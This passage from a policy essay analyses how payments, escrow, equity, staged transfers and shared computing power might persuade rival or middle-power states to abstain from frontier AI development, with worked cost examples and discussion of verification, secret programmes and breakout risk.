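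The same exchange could make abstention much cheaper. Suppose $70 trillion of the rival's V comes from the fear that the United States will develop frontier AI first. If both countries stop and each can verify that the other has stopped, V falls to $30 trillion, and the transfer the rival would require to abstain falls from $22 trillion to $1 trillion.

But a rival has a better chance of winning if it breaks the agreement while the leader has paused. If that chance doubled to 60%, the transfer needed for the rival to abstain would rise again to $10 trillion, unless the expected penalty rose by as much as the transfer otherwise would. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement based only on verification could become unstable if states thought a sudden breakout was plausible. The United States and China would need a way to stop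 violations as well as detect them.

Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which changes the balance between the giver and the recipient. Sharing power could mean handing over a frontier model, or giving another country a veto over how the leader develops and uses its AI. Such offers might persuade China where money could not, but would be much harder for the United States to make. Friedman argues that the concessions in *AI 2040* that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. According to Friedman, the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

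### A leader that stops paying

Even an affordable deal can fail if the recipient doubts that the payments will continue. Once the leading country has secured its position, it may no longer care whether the recipient restarts its programme. Justen warns that very advanced AI could let the leading country break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other states might refuse a deal because they believed this, even if it were false.

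Existing promises give states reason to doubt that a promised transfer would arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Promises of technology can also be short-lived. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups by how freely they could obtain advanced AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule before it took effect on 15 May, and officials announced the repeal on 13 May.

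The more a middle power doubts that the leader will keep paying, the larger the promised transfer must be. Suppose the leader promises it $15 billion a year for ten years, which adds up to the $150 billion it needs. If there is a 20% chance after each year that payments end for good, the middle power can expect only about $67 billion. To bring the expected total to $150 billion, the leader would have to promise almost $34 billion a year. This assumes that the middle power could not restart its programme if payments stopped, which is reasonable if its engineers have left and its chips are out of date.

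A rival has to worry about its sovereignty as well as whether it will be paid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to show it will not use a decisive advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty. If the rival doesn't believe this, it may attack before the leader gains the advantage. An aggressive leader and a peaceful one would both promise restraint, so the rival learns very little from the promise alone. To be believed, the leader has to do something early that an aggressive state would be unwilling to do, such as giving others a real veto over its most powerful systems.

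### A recipient that builds in secret

A state may also take the money and keep developing frontier AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state could spend billions of dollars on AI projects that break an agreement, and perhaps billions more on hiding them. The National Institute for Public Policy accuses China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. The United States has also broken or abandoned agreements, so China could make a similar complaint.

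Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The agreement they propose would therefore require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take around two years to reach the banned level of training. A state could still try to connect many small sites, or develop methods that need less computing.

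Suppose the middle power considers a secret programme with a 2% chance of success. The expected gain is $200 billion, the programme costs $100 billion and the added risk is equivalent to a $20 billion loss, so cheating would be worth $80 billion if nobody caught it. With a 50% chance of detection, the middle power must stand to lose at least $160 billion if caught to be deterred. Other penalties need to supply only $85 billion of that if the leader still owes it $75 billion and can withhold the money, but they must supply the full amount if the leader has already paid everything and cannot recover it.

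The recipient wants its money early, in case the leader stops paying, while the leader wants to pay late, in case the recipient cheats.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states publicly agree to punish any violator by more than it gains from the violation. This would deter the middle power in the example if other countries followed through. The threat is less convincing when success would make the violator too strong to punish. Manheim hopes a future superintelligence would treat the agreement as guidance on how to remedy the violation, but a state would be unwise to depend on that.

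### Equity, escrow, staged payment and computing power

A state that already holds equity does not have to wait for a foreign legislature to approve each payment. The middle power's $150 billion would have bought a little under 7% of Anthropic at the higher estimate of the company's value in early December 2026. If AI became more profitable, the state's compensation would grow along with the value of what it had given up.

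If a state is paid in developers' shares, the leader's government may control both the companies and the courts that protect those shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The possibility of a similar freeze would discourage a recipient from cheating, but would also make it less confident of keeping the shares. Shares held in several neutral countries would be safer from the leader. A state that owns equity in a developer also profits when that developer races ahead, so it might object to limits on the leader.

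Escrow means giving an asset to a third party, which releases it when an agreed condition is met. Justen suggests that each side could deposit something valuable and forfeit it, perhaps to the other side, if it broke the agreement. The 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis is a precedent. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, and Algeria, the mediator, released the money once the American hostages were free.

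Everyone could see whether the hostages had left Iran, but abstaining from AI has no such end point, so somebody would have to judge every year whether a state was complying, often on disputed evidence. Deposits of $150 billion are conceivable for an agreement with a middle power, but a deposit large enough to deter a state that expected to gain trillions of dollars and military dominance probably is not.

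Paying in stages limits how much either side can lose at once. The recipient might get one payment for halting a large training project, then another for admitting inspectors. Justen suggests that China could pause its programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke its word. This protects China but also keeps a breakout possible, as North Korea's intact reactor did. Small steps work best while both sides expect to need each other later. If the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, the next payment may no longer matter to it.

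Computing power can be the easiest benefit to take back. If the leader rents out chips in its own data centres, it can monitor how the recipient uses them and cut off access after a violation, or for any other reason. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on shared AI for its economy and public services, and then have to accept new demands to keep it. If the leader sends the chips to the recipient instead, the leader takes on the risk, because the recipient can keep using them after breaking the agreement.

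A middle power could combine these arrangements. For example, it might keep shares in a neutral country, receive yearly payments that stop after a violation, and run its own monitored data centres with chips that need foreign parts and servicing. Each side would then have something to lose for a long time. This could plausibly work at $150 billion, particularly if the state also depended on the leader's markets.

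A transfer would do much less to persuade a rival to abstain if the rival expected the leader to become too powerful to hold to account. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that windfall clauses and similar measures need an outside authority that can enforce them, and states have no such authority above them. It proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to pay for safety research. Voluntary membership avoids the need for a world government, but a leader could leave once it no longer needed the others.

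### Sharing money or sharing technology

Recipients often most want technology, but giving it to them may spread the capability the agreement is meant to contain. O'Keefe warns that a state could break the agreement and keep the chips and models shared with it. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues add that helping a lagging state could bring it close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

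Suppose shared chips and know-how cut the middle power's cost of trying from $200 billion to $100 billion and raise its chance of success from 5% to 8%. Under the condition for abstaining, its price then rises from $150 billion to $550 billion. Unless the shared chips and know-how are worth at least that much to it while it keeps the agreement, sharing them has made restraint less likely.

Paying states in cash avoids giving them a model or a method, and lets them spend the money on whatever they need. But they can also spend it on chips and engineers. A cash payment therefore needs limits on what the recipient can buy, or inspections of what it builds, just as a gift of technology does.

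Defenders of sharing technology reply that the leader can let other states use its AI without giving them the means to build their own. Justen suggests offering models one to three generations old, or specialised ones for fields such as healthcare. The leader could keep the models on its own servers, screen requests for dangerous uses and restrict rented chips to running existing models. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* considers splitting an encrypted model between the founding members, so that no member holds all of it. It also argues that members with a stake in a joint project would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves.

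This reply is convincing for medicine, education and public services, where an older or specialised model may be all a country needs. It is weaker for defence, because a state worried about its security will want the best available system and control over it, and the leader is trying not to share either.

*AI 2040* argues instead for spreading capability, because a small group with the only superintelligent AI could take control of the world. It favours having several companies in different countries advance slowly and in public, with the United States and China each able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down. Friedman objects that data centres deliberately left open to attack could tempt either country to strike first in a crisis. The choice between offering states money and offering them technology therefore depends partly on whether it seems more dangerous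 for too many states to have frontier AI or too few.
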